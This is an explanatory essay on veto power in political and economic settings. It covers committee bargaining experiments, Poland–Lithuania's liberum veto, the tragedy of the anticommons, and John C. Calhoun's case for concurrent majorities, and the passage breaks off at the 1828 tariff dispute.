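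Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, tested bargaining in a laboratory, using committees with a veto player and control committees without one. Sung's *Dissertation abstract* (2007) describes the design. After a rejection, the money at stake shrank by 50 per cent in "urgent" committees and by 5 per cent in the others. Committees with a veto player took longer to decide, which wasted money, and reached less consensus. Winter's theory had not predicted either effect. Members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than veto players, and members of the control committees were in between.

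The veto was especially valuable to a member making the proposal. Sung concluded that limiting veto players' right to propose, for example by keeping them from chairing committees, would greatly reduce their power. Members asked to support a proposal usually held out for a larger share than the theory predicted, except for veto players in the committees with little urgency, whose predicted share was already very large.

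### When each division becomes the next status quo

Many committees meet repeatedly, and their last agreement stands until they reach a new one. Nunnari shows how a veto holder can then increase its share step by step, because each deal weakens the member whose vote it needs next. Suppose three members start with 20 tokens each. The veto holder proposes 33 for itself, 27 for one partner and nothing for the third member, and the partner agrees. In the next round, the veto holder can turn to the excluded member, who now has nothing, and propose 50 for itself and 10 for that member.

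A patient partner will foresee this and demand more in return for its support, which slows the process. In the equilibrium Nunnari analyses, the veto holder still ends up with nearly everything, whatever the starting division. If only the other two members can make proposals, the veto holder just keeps its initial share.

Nunnari tested the model with 96 students at the University of California San Diego, in committees of three with one veto player. In each round, each committee divided 60 tokens worth two dollars in total. A computer drew the first status quo at random, and each round's outcome became the status quo for the next. After every round, the game continued with a probability of one half in some sessions and three quarters in others, which gave committees in the latter more reason to think ahead.

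The veto players' average share rose over the rounds, but more slowly in the committees with the longer horizon. When a veto player held at least 40 of the 60 tokens, they still held at least 40 in the next round 97 or 98 per cent of the time. In the committees with the shorter horizon, a veto player's successful proposal on average added about 13 tokens to their own share, took about 21 from the richer of the other two members and gave about 8 to the poorer.

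The theory predicted that a division giving all three members a substantial share would break down at once, but divisions that gave everyone at least 15 tokens survived the next round 55 per cent of the time with the shorter horizon and 80 per cent with the longer one. *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining* (2025) offers a possible reason. In its model, members without a veto protect each other if they are patient and start with large shares, since each knows that if the other loses everything now, the veto holder can later win that member's vote with a small share. A simple concern for fairness fits the voting less well, because members were no more likely to support a proposal that gave more to the third member.

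The participants were students playing for small sums without discussion, and the only thing at stake was who got the tokens. A legislature also makes decisions that benefit all its members, and a veto holder who blocks one of those loses something too. The experiment is better evidence that a veto holder can use the veto to take from others than of how much a veto holder will take in practice.

### Vetoes without the right to propose

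Taking away a veto holder's right to propose may protect the other members less when they don't know what the veto holder will accept. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) studies a proposer with this uncertainty. Suppose a council wants a large grant for a library, and a mayor with a veto prefers a smaller one, but the council doesn't know how much smaller. If the council proposes a large sum, the mayor may veto it, leaving the library with nothing. The council can instead approve a range and let the mayor choose an amount within it. When a veto is likely enough, the council's best choice is to offer the full range, and the mayor often gets his or her preferred amount without proposing anything.

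People may also value a veto for reasons other than its strength. The experiment in *Why do People Veto?* (2000) used a bargaining game in which one person proposes and another responds, with the responder holding one of three degrees of veto power. Before playing, responders stated the guaranteed sum of money that each version was worth to them. Proposers feared stronger vetoes, but responders cared only whether they had one.

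If everyone has a veto, nobody can make potential partners compete for a place in the coalition, because every vote is necessary. Members may still receive different shares. *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2018) models negotiations that may break down after a failed round, leaving each member with a fixed fallback payoff. In this model, a member with a better fallback gets a larger share under unanimity, but can be at a disadvantage under majority rule, because the proposer can leave out a member who demands more and include one who will accept less.

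## The liberum veto in Poland–Lithuania

Poland and Lithuania formed a single state, the Commonwealth, from 1569 until its neighbours finished dividing it up in 1795. Its parliament, the Sejm, consisted of the king, a Senate of bishops and high officials, and a chamber of deputies. Local assemblies of nobles, called sejmiks, elected the deputies and gave them instructions. From the second half of the seventeenth century, the liberum veto, or "free veto", allowed a single deputy to end a session by objecting, and everything the session had agreed on lapsed.

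Supporters justified the liberum veto by the legal equality of all nobles. A deputy had to answer for the Sejm's decisions to the sejmik that sent him, and many nobles thought that outvoting even one district violated that equality.

### From consensus to veto

For a long time the Sejm aimed at unanimity without letting one person block all its business. Czapliński (1970), in *Polish Seym in the Light of Recent Research*, counted 69 Sejms between 1572 and 1652, excluding those that met to elect a king, and only 11 passed no laws. Opponents of a bill often kept their opinion but did not protest publicly. The chamber could also drop a disputed bill and pass the rest. According to a diary of the Sejm of 1611, the contested bills were "crossed out and torn" on the last night, and 140 others remained when the session closed at two in the morning. Some laws passed despite objections, including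 one in 1634 to which, an observer from Gdańsk noted, "not everybody gave his consent".

This depended on deputies being willing to give way. In the sixteenth century they often arrived with broad powers and did not treat their instructions as absolutely binding. By the later seventeenth century most saw themselves as agents of their own sejmik, which made them harder to persuade.

In 1652 Władysław Siciński, a deputy from the Trakai region of Lithuania, refused to let the Sejm continue past its legal time limit, and the session ended without passing any laws. Many accounts call this the first use of the liberum veto, although Siciński objected only to the extra time. In 1669 Adam Olizar, a deputy from Kyiv, broke up a Sejm that still had time left. In 1688 a Sejm collapsed before it had elected its marshal, the deputy who chaired the chamber.

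In *„Seym ten bez początku zaczął się, bez końca kończy się”*, Kucharski (2019) traces a further change to 1698, when the new king Augustus II called a Sejm to reconcile the country after a disputed election. Until then, an objector had to give a reason, even if only a pretext, and the stoppage was supposed to last only until the chamber dealt with the objection. In 1698 about twenty deputies attended the opening, half of them Lithuanian. Several of the Lithuanians read out instructions ordering them to break up the Sejm unconditionally. They told the king that they had sworn to do so on the first day, and that they risked their property, honours and even lives if they failed. They wanted a "mounted Sejm" instead, an armed assembly of the nobility in a field.

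The session lasted thirteen days and never elected a marshal. Kucharski's conclusion that nobody could limit the veto after this precedent seems too strong, since Sejms passed laws in 1699, 1724 and 1726. But an objector no longer needed a complaint that the chamber could satisfy.

### The record

Historians count about 150 Sejms between 1573 and 1763, of which 53 passed no laws. Jacek Jędruch attributed 32 of these failures to the veto. Combined with Czapliński's figures, these totals imply that about one Sejm in six failed before the mid-seventeenth century and about one in two afterwards. The comparison is rough because the two counts may not include exactly the same assemblies.

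The worst period came under the two kings from the Saxon house of Wettin. Perłakowski (2021), in *Between Liberty and Crisis*, describes a mixed record under Augustus II (1697–1733) and a near-standstill under his son Augustus III. Fourteen Sejms met between 1735 and 1762, and only the one in 1736 passed any laws.

Sejms also failed for reasons other than the veto. Augustus II called off the Sejm of 1728 because he was gravely ill, and he died during the one that met in January 1733. Factions could also use up the time. In 1740 the Potocki family's party exploited a quarrel over tax reductions until the session ended with nothing passed, although tax bills were ready. In 1746 the opposition drew out the debates until the deputies dispersed, after some of them had protested against continuing by candlelight.

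Perłakowski distinguishes the right to reject a law from the *liberum rumpo*, the right to break up the proceedings, and considers the second more dangerous because it kept the chamber from reading and discussing bills. In practice the two are hard to tell apart. A session lasted about six weeks and could be extended only if nobody objected, so a faction could waste the six weeks and then have one deputy refuse an extension. The number of failed sessions a historian attributes to the veto therefore depends partly on how they classify such cases.

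### Why one objection did so much damage

A veto over single bills would have been far less harmful. Suppose a Sejm has 140 bills, and each has a 1 per cent chance of meeting an objector who won't give way. If the chamber can drop disputed bills, as in 1611, it loses one or two on average. If all the bills stand or fall together, the chance that they pass is 0.99 to the power of 140, or about 24 per cent, so the Sejm passes nothing about three times in four.

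The rule also let opponents of a popular bill block it by objecting to something else. The Sejm of 1719–20 failed over the king's decision to give a Saxon minister, Jakub Heinrich Flemming, command of part of the army. Russia and Prussia were behind the protest because they wanted to keep the Commonwealth out of an alliance against Russia. In 1754 the Czartoryski family and its allies broke up a Sejm because they feared it would annul a division of estates from which they had gained. In 1762 the deputy Stanisław Poniatowski ended a Sejm on the pretext that a minister's son had obtained his noble rank illegally. Poniatowski became king two years later and then tried to reform the Sejm.

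Unanimity also made obstruction cheap to buy, since Hamilton's foreign power would have had to bribe only one deputy, but that deputy could not hold out without powerful backers, as the historian Mindaugas Šapoka explains in ldkistorija.lt's *Liberum veto*. After protesting, he left the hall or a group of protectors hurried him out, because anyone who stayed faced persuasion and threats. The majority would search the city for him and post guards at its gates. Rank also mattered. The chamber had to take notice of the Vilnius deputies, who sat at the front, but it could simply fail to hear an objection from the Minsk deputies at the back. Every deputy had the legal right to veto, but those who could use it effectively were mostly magnates (members of the great landowning families) and their clients.

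Foreign courts worked through these families. Russia and Prussia broke up the Sejm of 1719–20 with the help of the hetmans, the army's commanders, who resented recent limits on their powers. Russia was also behind the failures later in 1720 and in 1722. In 1724 Augustus II reached an agreement with the hetmans, and the Sejm succeeded. Another succeeded in 1726 because the Russian and Prussian envoys failed to cooperate. Together, these cases suggest that foreign envoys needed to coordinate and to have a domestic quarrel to exploit.

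Between 1729 and 1732 France joined Russia and Prussia in an informal alliance against the Sejm. French diplomats held that every Sejm under the Wettins should fail, because France did not want another member of that family on the throne. Russia's main concern later was to prevent the enlargement of the army, which deputies had called for at successive Sejms since at least 1726. Russia opposed the reform in 1738 and brought down the Sejm that was to enact it in 1744.

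### Confederated Sejms

The main way around the veto was a confederation, a sworn league of nobles formed for a stated purpose. A Sejm that met under a confederation decided by majority. The law provided for a confederation whenever the throne was empty, and in an emergency nobles could also form one during a king's lifetime. In 1696 the deputy Łukasz Horodyński broke up the Sejm that was to arrange the election of a new king, and the nobles revived it almost at once by forming a confederation.

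The most productive example was the "Silent Sejm" of 1717. It followed an armed revolt by a confederation of nobles against the Saxon troops in the country. The king and the confederates negotiated for months, and a ceremonial session on 1 February ratified the result. Its laws gave the army a small permanent budget and reduced the powers of the hetmans and the sejmiks. Many histories say that Russian soldiers surrounded the building and that the Russian envoy forbade anyone to speak. Perłakowski rejects this account, arguing that the confederates had excluded the envoy from the final negotiations and that the session included speeches and even some objections.

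Confederations were an unreliable substitute for a working parliament. Someone had to organise each one, usually in the middle of a crisis, and the king's opponents could also form them. In 1732 the Russian envoy had instructions to break up the Sejm and, if he failed, to set up a confederation against the king in Lithuania.

Between Sejms, the king governed with councils of senators. The councils decided by majority, but their resolutions needed the Sejm's approval. The sejmiks also made urgent decisions themselves. These arrangements kept the Commonwealth functioning from year to year, but it could not use them to carry out large reforms of the army or taxation.

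### The case for the veto

Defenders of the veto thought the king was the greater danger. A deputy argued in 1616 that only the right of protest enabled the nobles to "protect their freedom from harmful and dangerous constitutions" (laws). Czapliński finds this less absurd than it sounds, because Polish kings could give supporters lucrative estates and coveted offices, which he believes would nearly always have won them a majority. Robert Walpole kept control of the British Parliament by similar means.

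Majority rule would thus have been vulnerable to a king with many favours to distribute, but under unanimity it was enough to secure one deputy. The risk from unanimity grew as the king weakened and Russia became stronger. Šapoka notes that King John Casimir (1648–68) supported the veto as a way to control hostile Sejms, so it was not a consistent check on the Crown.

Later defenders make broader claims for the veto. The political scientist Dalibor Roháč credits it with helping to preserve limited government and religious tolerance while much of Europe suffered despotism and religious hatred. But the nobles had guaranteed equal rights for different creeds in 1573, almost eighty years before Siciński's protest, so tolerance did not originate with the power to break up a Sejm. Claude Backvis, a historian of the Commonwealth, valued the long debates held in search of agreement because they gave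 the nobles a political education. The American politician John C. Calhoun cited Poland when he argued that every major interest should have a veto.

### Rousseau, Mably and Wielhorski

Reforms in 1764–66 introduced majority voting on most economic and tax matters and banned binding instructions from the sejmiks. In 1768 a Sejm under Russian pressure kept unanimity for "matters of state" and protected it in cardinal laws. Opponents of Russia and the king formed the Confederation of Bar that year and sent the nobleman Michał Wielhorski to seek help in France. Wielhorski also asked the philosophers Gabriel Bonnot de Mably and Jean-Jacques Rousseau for advice on reforming the constitution. *Instytucja liberum veto w perspektywie francusko-polskiej* (Salczyński, 2026) compares their answers with the book Wielhorski published in 1775.

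Mably thought that every other reform would be useless while the veto survived. He wrote that it could turn any citizen into a despot over the general will of the nation. The nobles were so attached to the veto that he did not propose abolishing it. He wanted an objection to block only the bill under discussion, without cancelling earlier decisions or ending the session. According to Salczyński, an objection would also need the unanimous support of one thirty-third of the deputies, after they had consulted their sejmik. In earlier drafts for Wielhorski, Mably had required the support of all the deputies of one province. He hoped that the weakened veto would fall out of use and that later generations would wonder how their ancestors could have loved it.

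Wielhorski saw that, under the plan, a magnate in the pay of a foreign power could get his own clients elected at one sejmik and so control the veto of a whole province. A higher threshold makes bribery harder only if the people who must agree are independent of each other.

In 1766 Wielhorski defended the veto in the Sejm, blaming the crisis on declining morals. By 1775 he described it as a chain with which the country's enemies bound its freedom. He proposed allowing it only against bills that the sejmiks had not had a chance to discuss, and an objection would stop only the bill concerned. He held up the Roman tribunes as a better model, saying that their veto applied only to executive business, although the tribune Octavius had used it to block a land law.

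In *Considerations on the Government of Poland*, published in 1782 after his death, Rousseau called the veto a former guarantee of freedom that had become "an instrument of oppression". He wanted to keep it only for fundamental laws. He argued that founding a political community requires everyone's consent, so repealing its fundamental laws should too. For other decisions, the required majority would depend on their importance. He suggested three quarters for legislation, two thirds for matters of state, and a bare majority for elections and current business, though he did not insist on these figures. He proposed the death penalty for anyone who still tried to stop the whole Sejm.

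This would have freed most business from the veto but kept it for the fundamental laws. Rousseau counted the election of kings among these laws, although elections had repeatedly brought civil war and foreign troops. Under his proposal, one deputy could have prevented the country from adopting a hereditary monarchy.

Rousseau also described a way to keep the full veto. If one person blocked a nearly unanimous decision, a special court of the most respected men in the nation would try him six months later. The court could only condemn him to death or grant him rewards and honours for life. Rousseau wanted to make the veto so dangerous that only someone convinced he was saving the country would use it. He admitted that modern people would never adopt such a law.

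The trial would certainly have raised the price of a bribe, but the penalty might have deterred honest objectors more than bribed ones. A deputy in foreign pay could have fled within the six months, while an honest one would have faced judges from the same nation that had almost unanimously disagreed with him.

### Did the veto destroy the state?

The Constitution of 3 May 1791 abolished the veto and established majority rule. It was adopted by a confederated Sejm, where the veto did not apply. Russia invaded the following year. In 1793 another confederated Sejm, meeting at Grodno under Russian and Prussian pressure, ratified the second partition of the country. The third partition ended the Commonwealth in 1795.

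Šapoka doubts that abolishing the liberum veto earlier would have saved the Commonwealth. Even after a Sejm passed laws, the sejmiks might reject them and the nobles might not carry them out. A stronger Sejm might also have used its power to weaken the king further. Russia also had means other than the veto of getting its way. In 1733 most nobles at the royal election supported Stanisław Leszczyński, but Russian troops put Augustus III on the throne.

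The best counterevidence comes from 1738 to 1748. The king's court and, increasingly, the Czartoryski family supported a larger army and the taxes to pay for it, and a commission had prepared a plan. All five Sejms of those years failed. The army stayed on the budget of 1717 while neighbouring armies grew, a clear case of policy decay. Perłakowski calls the decade the last, wasted chance for reform under the Saxon kings, and blames the Potockis' opposition and, above all, Russia's hostility.

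Without the veto, at least one of these Sejms would plausibly have passed a reform. Russia would then have had to use a confederation or an army to overturn it, which would have cost more than supporting a few obstructive deputies. It is unknown whether the Commonwealth could have withstood either. The earlier record is also evidence against blaming unanimity alone, because five in six Sejms passed laws when the chamber could still set a disputed bill aside.

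## Moscow's empty shops and the cost of many owners who can refuse

Vetoes also exist outside parliaments, wherever several owners or officials must agree before anyone can use a building, a piece of land or an invention. In the early 1990s many shops in Moscow stood empty while traders sold cigarettes, liquor and almost anything else from kiosks on the pavements outside. The mayor estimated in 1993 that the city had 16,000 kiosks. Michael Heller argued in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998) that the shops stayed empty because too many bodies each had the right to block their use.

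Soviet law had given state property the highest level of protection, so more officials had to agree before anyone could change its use. These officials had little freedom to refuse under central planning, but once planning ended they could demand money for their consent. Heller listed thirteen governmental and quasi-governmental bodies with a say over commercial property. Ordinary flats had far fewer claimants and were privatised quickly.

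*Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia* (Sawers 2010) offers a more ordinary explanation for Moscow's kiosks. A kiosk cost less to set up than a shop, and Russian banks made practically no loans under 20,000 dollars to small businesses. A lender who could not rely on the courts could still carry off a kiosk, but could not easily take over a lease. Staying small and mobile also helped traders avoid tax inspectors, corrupt officials and organised crime. Sawers sees no paradox in the kiosks, because informal traders dominate retail in many poor countries that never had Soviet property law.

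Both explanations may be partly right. Nobody counted the empty shops or recorded why each was empty. Some of Sawers's evidence also fits Heller's account. In the mid-2000s, getting a Russian business licence took 22 procedures and 531 days on average, which suggests that many offices could delay or refuse it.

### Overuse and underuse

In the tragedy of the commons, herders share a pasture and none has the right to keep the others out. A herder who adds a cow gets all its milk, while the damage to the grass falls on everyone, so the herders may keep adding cows until the grass is gone. In an anticommons, several people each have the right to keep others out, so nobody can use the resource without the consent of them all. The tragedy of the anticommons is that a valuable resource then goes underused or unused.

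People can avoid either tragedy by agreeing on rules. As Sawers notes, Boston limited grazing on its Common to seventy milk cows in 1646. The owners of an anticommons could likewise agree on terms for its use.

### Why separate fees leave the owners worse off

Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, modelled Heller's idea mathematically. They imagined a car park beside a village, with ample parking a mile away. As the car park fills up, a place there becomes less convenient and drivers will pay less for it. One owner sells green permits and another sells red ones, and every driver needs both.

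To keep the numbers simple, measure use as a share of the cars that would come if parking were free, and fees as a share of what a driver would pay to park there when it is empty. If the value of a place falls steadily as cars arrive, use equals 1 minus the total price. Suppose the other owners' fees add up to *s* and one owner charges *p*. That owner earns

*p* × (1 − *s* − *p*).

This is largest when *p* is half of 1 − *s*, which makes the fee equal to the remaining use, 1 − *s* − *p*. Every owner makes the same calculation, so all *n* owners charge the same fee and *p* = 1 − *np*. Each owner therefore charges 1/(*n* + 1), and use falls to 1/(*n* + 1).

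| Owners | Fee each charges | Total price | Use | Total revenue | Revenue per owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Each new seller raises the total price here, because a driver has to buy from all of them. In other markets, more sellers usually mean lower prices, because buyers can choose among them. The owners lose too, since each of the nine would earn almost three times as much if they set a joint price of 0.50 and shared the income.

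Yet no owner gains by cutting its fee if the others keep theirs unchanged. If one of two owners charges 0.25 instead of 0.33, use rises from 0.33 to 0.42. That owner's income falls from 0.111 to 0.104, while the other's rises from 0.111 to 0.139.

The loss is as large as in an equivalent commons. If two people can each admit cars and neither can exclude the other's, use is two thirds instead of one third, and total revenue is again 0.22. But people may behave differently in the two cases. *From 'Tragedy' to 'Disaster'* (Parisi, Vanneste and colleagues, 2006) reports experiments in which participants acted more opportunistically in an anticommons than in an equivalent commons.

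The model assumes that owners want income, but a zealot may turn down any payment. Buchanan and Yoon acknowledge that officials who issue permits may not want income, and that the law may let them refuse only for good reason.

### Why deals fail, and what can help

In the car park, nobody bargains, and each owner sets a fee without considering the losses it causes the others. The remedy is a single seller who offers one permit at one price and divides the income among the owners, but they must first agree to join and agree on their shares. The single seller's price may still be too high for an invention. That price suits a car park, where fewer cars mean less crowding, but an invention doesn't get crowded, so every user the price deters is a loss.

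Hold-up is a deliberate refusal. Suppose a developer needs five plots worth 50 each to assemble a site worth 400. The developer buys four for 60 each, or 240 in all, and could resell them for 200. The fifth plot would raise the land's value from 200 to 400, so its owner can ask for almost 200. At that price the developer would spend nearly 440 on a site worth 400, so a developer who foresees this will not buy the first plot.

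Deals can also fail when every owner is reasonable, because finding the owners, checking their titles and drawing up contracts takes time and money. If this costs 10 per owner and the project would gain 150, 15 owners are enough to cancel the gain, even if none of them asks for more than the market price. Measures such as a public register of owners or one office that handles every permit can reduce these transaction costs.

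A liability rule is a stronger remedy, because it takes away the owner's right to refuse. Anyone may use the resource after paying compensation that a court or a formula sets. This prevents hold-up and stops separate fees from piling up, but the parties may spend heavily arguing over the sum. The official price may also be too low for an owner who is especially attached to the property.

Compulsory purchase with compensation (eminent domain in the United States) works in a similar way, except that a public authority orders the sale. In *Kelo v. New London*, the US Supreme Court allowed it even for private economic development. Cunningham (2013) suggests that hold-up among landowners may justify this kind of intervention.

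Alternatively, the owners could vote on whether to sell all their plots together. If there are 20 owners and a sale needs 16 votes, it takes five to block it, so a single owner cannot hold up the rest. The developer also has only one deal to negotiate. But the majority may accept a price that leaves the other owners worse off, which vetoes are meant to prevent.

### What happens in experiments

Depoorter and Vanneste, in *Putting Humpty Dumpty Back Together*, surveyed about 300 students at Ghent University. Each student imagined owning one of five parts, each with a market value of 50 dollars. The average asking price was about 65 dollars when a buyer needed only two of the parts. It rose to 70 when the buyer needed three, 76 when the buyer needed four, and 100 when the buyer needed all five and so could not replace any owner with another.

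Other students were told how much the buyer would gain from combining all five parts. For gains between 300 and 10,000 dollars, each student asked for about a quarter of the gain. The five prices together exceeded the whole gain, so the buyer would have had to bargain them down or walk away. When the buyer had only a 10 per cent chance of the gain, owners still asked for about 14 per cent of the full amount each, and together they demanded seven times the buyer's expected gain. These were hypothetical opening prices, and real owners might have lowered theirs.

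Participants bargained for real money in the experiments reported in *A “More-is-Better” heuristic in anticommons dilemmas* (de Kwaadsteniet, Gross and van Dijk, 2023). The first experiment had 123 people in groups of three. In each group, two sellers held the pieces of a four-piece puzzle, and the buyer earned a bonus only by buying all four. In each of 20 rounds, the sellers named their lowest prices while the buyer named the most he or she would pay each of them. The buyer failed to get the whole puzzle 42 per cent of the time when each seller had two pieces, and 63 per cent of the time when one had three and the other had one.

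Sellers with more pieces demanded more, and buyers offered them more, even though the buyer needed both sellers equally. Failures became rarer over the rounds. In a second experiment with a 100-piece puzzle, a split of 99 to 1 did not significantly increase failures. Both sides named their prices simultaneously and without discussion, so many failures may have come from bad guesses about what the other side would accept rather than from deliberate hold-up.

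When people can make several offers, they usually reach a deal. *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game* (Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues, 2009) found that participants started out more aggressively when they had several rounds to bargain, but nearly all exchanges eventually took place. Both sides were less aggressive when delay cost them money.

The last seller does not always do best, although the example of the five plots suggests otherwise. In *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-assembly Problem*, a buyer dealt with two sellers. Delays and failures increased when a sale was binding even if the buyer could not get the other plot. If either seller earned more under these contracts, it was the first to bargain, and most sellers preferred to go first. This setting was easier than most real land deals because it had only two sellers, full information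 and no cost of delay.

Winn and McCarter tested compulsory purchase in *Who's Holding Out?*. Without it, participants lost 18.8 per cent of the possible gains to delays and failed deals, and much of the loss came from buyers who offered too little. With it, they lost 19.4 per cent, because they spent money trying to influence the official valuation and because some owners had to sell land that they valued more than the buyer did. Giving the buyer a less valuable alternative plot cut the loss to 10.1 per cent and almost eliminated failed deals. The Ghent students had likewise asked for less when the buyer could do without some of them.

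Another design lets owners name their own compensation. In *Laboratory Experiments of Land Assembly Without Eminent Domain* (2022), owners publicly declared a price, paid property tax on it and had to sell to any developer who offered it. They risked a higher tax bill if they declared too much and a low sale price if they declared too little. Two versions of this tax were tested, and both led to more completed sites and larger gains than ordinary taxation. According to the Mercatus Center, total gains were 124 per cent higher in the better version, although sellers held out more often than theory predicted. This suggests that a liability rule can work without an official valuation, at least in a laboratory.

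### The dispute over biomedical patents

In 1998 Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg applied the argument to medical research. In the 1980s, the United States had extended patent protection to basic findings, many of them from university laboratories. De Kwaadsteniet and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to sell a genetic test and might need licences for several patented regions of one chromosome. Heller and Eisenberg warned that so many rights could slow the development of useful products. They also thought scientists tended to overrate their own discoveries and might therefore ask too much for them.

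Later surveys found that patents rarely blocked research. John Walsh and colleagues interviewed people in the American drug industry and universities in the early 2000s and then surveyed academic researchers. Hardly any of these researchers had abandoned or delayed a project because of someone else's patent. Companies bought licences, found ways around patents or challenged them in court, and many academics used patented methods without checking. Academics had more trouble getting materials, such as cell lines, from other laboratories.

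In *Gridlock Economy*, an essay on the Porchlight Books website, Heller replies that innovators don't advertise the projects they abandon. A survey of working researchers can also miss products that no company ever tried to develop. This objection is fair, but it makes his claim hard to test. The surveys are good evidence that patents rarely stopped academic research, but weaker evidence about commercial drugs. They also suggest that a right to refuse does little harm if its holders seldom enforce it.

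### How far the comparison with politics goes

Politicians with vetoes can behave much like the owners of the car park. Suppose a railway bill needs the votes of five parties, and each demands a local project costing a quarter of the railway's benefits. Together, the projects would cost more than the railway is worth, just as the students' asking prices exceeded the buyer's gain. The parties would do better if they all agreed to demand less, but none gains by reducing its demand alone.

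The main difference is that an owner can lawfully sell consent, while a deputy who does so is taking a bribe. A ban on such payments makes hold-up less profitable, but it also makes it harder to compensate people whom a decision would hurt. Politicians can offer public spending instead, or combine several issues in one package, but some objectors, such as a community that fears losing its language, may refuse any sum. Political promises of later payment are also less reliable than a contract between owners, because the next parliament can repeal them.

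Another difference is that an empty shop earns nothing for the officials who withhold their consent, whereas a veto player may want the law to stay as it is, so blocking a change isn't necessarily a waste. Even with property, calling something underused is a value judgement, as Sawers points out. Buchanan and Yoon accept that environmental agencies have prevented some harmful development as well as some worthwhile development.

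Every additional owner of the car park raises the total price, but an additional veto player in Tsebelis's model may change nothing if its position falls within the range of the others' positions. The difference arises because Tsebelis's players accept any improvement, while the owners charge for their consent. A party that wants a reform but still demands a reward for its vote behaves more like an owner.

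Owners can also end an anticommons by selling all their rights to one buyer. The closest political equivalent is to give every veto to one person or body, which would make decisions easier but remove the protection that Montesquieu saw in dividing power.

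## Calhoun's case for giving every major interest a veto

The American politician John C. Calhoun (1782–1850) argued that each major interest in a society needs the power to stop the government. Calhoun was vice-president from 1825 to 1832, then a senator for South Carolina for most of the rest of his life, and a leading defender of slavery. He made the argument in *A Disquisition on Government*, published in 1851 and reprinted in *Union and Liberty* (1992). Montesquieu thought that dividing power among separate branches of government protected people, but Calhoun thought it protected nobody if the same majority controlled every branch.

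### From self-interest to the veto

Calhoun starts with three premises he considers beyond dispute: people need society, society needs government, and people feel what happens to themselves more strongly than what happens to others. He avoids calling this last tendency selfish because he regards it as a fact about human nature, not a vice. Without government, people would fight each other. But the people who run a government have the same nature, so they will use its powers for their own benefit unless something stops them.

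Calhoun argues that a higher authority could not stop officials from abusing their power, since it would become the real government and its holders could abuse it in the same way. A deliberately weak government could not defend the country. Elections help by making officials answer to voters, and he thinks they would be enough if every law affected everyone alike. But where interests conflict, elections only transfer power from officials to the majority, whose members also put their own interests first.

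Calhoun's main example is public spending. Suppose two regions each pay 50 million dollars in taxes, and the government spends 70 million in one and 30 million in the other. The first region gains 20 million and the second loses 20 million. He calls the gainers tax-consumers and the losers tax-payers, and expects them to form hostile parties. This accounting leaves out who benefits from what the money buys. If the 70 million pays for a navy, the ships also protect the other region. Even so, a majority can tax both regions equally and spend the money in ways that benefit one far more than the other.

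Calhoun doubts that the usual checks would restrain such a majority. The losing side may win the next election, but he expects parties to become more ruthless when their hold on power is insecure. Party discipline can also leave about a quarter of the community in control, if just over half the community supports a party and just over half the party decides its policy. A written constitution does not help much by itself, because the majority will read its own powers broadly and has the means to enforce that reading.

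Calhoun therefore wants the government to ask each interest separately. He calls a majority of all voters in the community a numerical majority. A concurrent majority exists only when every major interest agrees, usually through a majority of its own members. Suppose a country has 60 voters in manufacturing and 40 in farming, and 55 manufacturers and 5 farmers support a tariff. The tariff has a numerical majority of 60 to 40 but no concurrent majority, because 35 of the 40 farmers oppose it.

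Calhoun argues that giving vetoes to a few large interests would prevent most exploitation, because too few people would be left to exploit for much gain. If 51 people in a community of 100 take 1,000 dollars from each of the other 49, each taker gains about 961 dollars. If the takers need the consent of all but five people and must share the proceeds with everyone who consents, each gains only about 53 dollars. Calhoun adds that a country with such vetoes can safely let more people vote, since the poor could not use their numbers to take control.

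### Why Calhoun expected compromise

Calhoun argues that giving every major interest a veto need not paralyze the government, because people compromise when they must act and can only act together. His example is the jury. All twelve jurors must agree, often on evidence that divides experienced judges, yet they rarely fail to reach a verdict. He thinks the need to agree makes jurors listen to each other, and that majority verdicts would bring party feeling into the jury room.

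Jurors are supposed to have no stake in the case, but an interest gets a veto because it has a stake in the decision. Calhoun answers that political interests have stronger reasons to agree than jurors do, including love of their country and fear of anarchy if the government stops. But a veto on a new law does not usually stop the government, and those who benefit from the old law can wait. Calhoun's argument works best for decisions such as replacing an expiring budget or responding to an invasion, where every veto holder would suffer if they failed to agree.

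He also expects vetoes to improve people's character. Rice (1991), in *John C. Calhoun*, highlights his claim that they would replace antipathy with "kind feelings" and a rivalry to promote each other's interests. That claim fits badly with his first premises. If people put themselves first so strongly that every majority is dangerous, a veto holder should be tempted to demand a reward for consenting. Calhoun could reply that an interest which can't win control of the government gains more from cooperation. However, in Kagel, Sung and Winter's laboratory committees, veto players were less willing to compromise than the other members.

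### Poland, Rome and Britain

Calhoun cites Poland as proof that even an extreme veto can work. Its government lasted more than two centuries, he writes, and its armies saved Vienna from the Turks. He blames its fall on neighbours who manipulated the election of its kings.

The relief of Vienna in 1683 partly supports Calhoun, because single deputies had already begun to break up Sejms by then. But for much of the two centuries he cites, the Sejm could still set a disputed bill aside. The Sejm's near-standstill under Augustus III counts against him, and foreign courts exploited the veto as well as royal elections.

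The Six Nations, a confederacy of Native American peoples in what is now New York State, are a less extreme example. Calhoun describes a council of 42 delegates, each with a veto, and credits it with making the confederacy the most powerful in the region. He describes no specific decisions, so his account does not show how the delegates reached agreement or how often they failed to.

Calhoun argues that the tribunes' veto turned Rome from an oppressive aristocracy into a strong republic by giving the plebeians a share of power. He sees a similar balance in Britain, where the king represented those who lived on taxes, the House of Commons represented those who paid them, and the House of Lords stood between the two. But Hamilton had observed decades earlier that British kings no longer refused bills, so the balance depended more on royal influence than on the use of the veto.

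Calhoun concedes that the tribunes could not protect the people of conquered provinces, who had no veto of their own and whom Roman governors plundered. The wealth taken from them eventually helped to corrupt the republic. He treats this as a danger the tribunate was not designed to meet. The plunder also shows that people who share power through mutual vetoes can still exploit those outside the arrangement.

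### The tariff and the Nullification Crisis

Calhoun developed these ideas during a dispute over import duties. He had supported a tariff in 1816, but by 1828 many Southerners thought duties had become a permanent subsidy to Northern industry. The introduction to *Letter from James Madison to Edward Everett* explains that tariffs let manufacturers, who were mostly in the North, charge higher prices to buyers, who were mostly in the South and West. When Congress raised duties sharply in 1828, Calhoun secretly drafted a protest for South Carolina's legislature.

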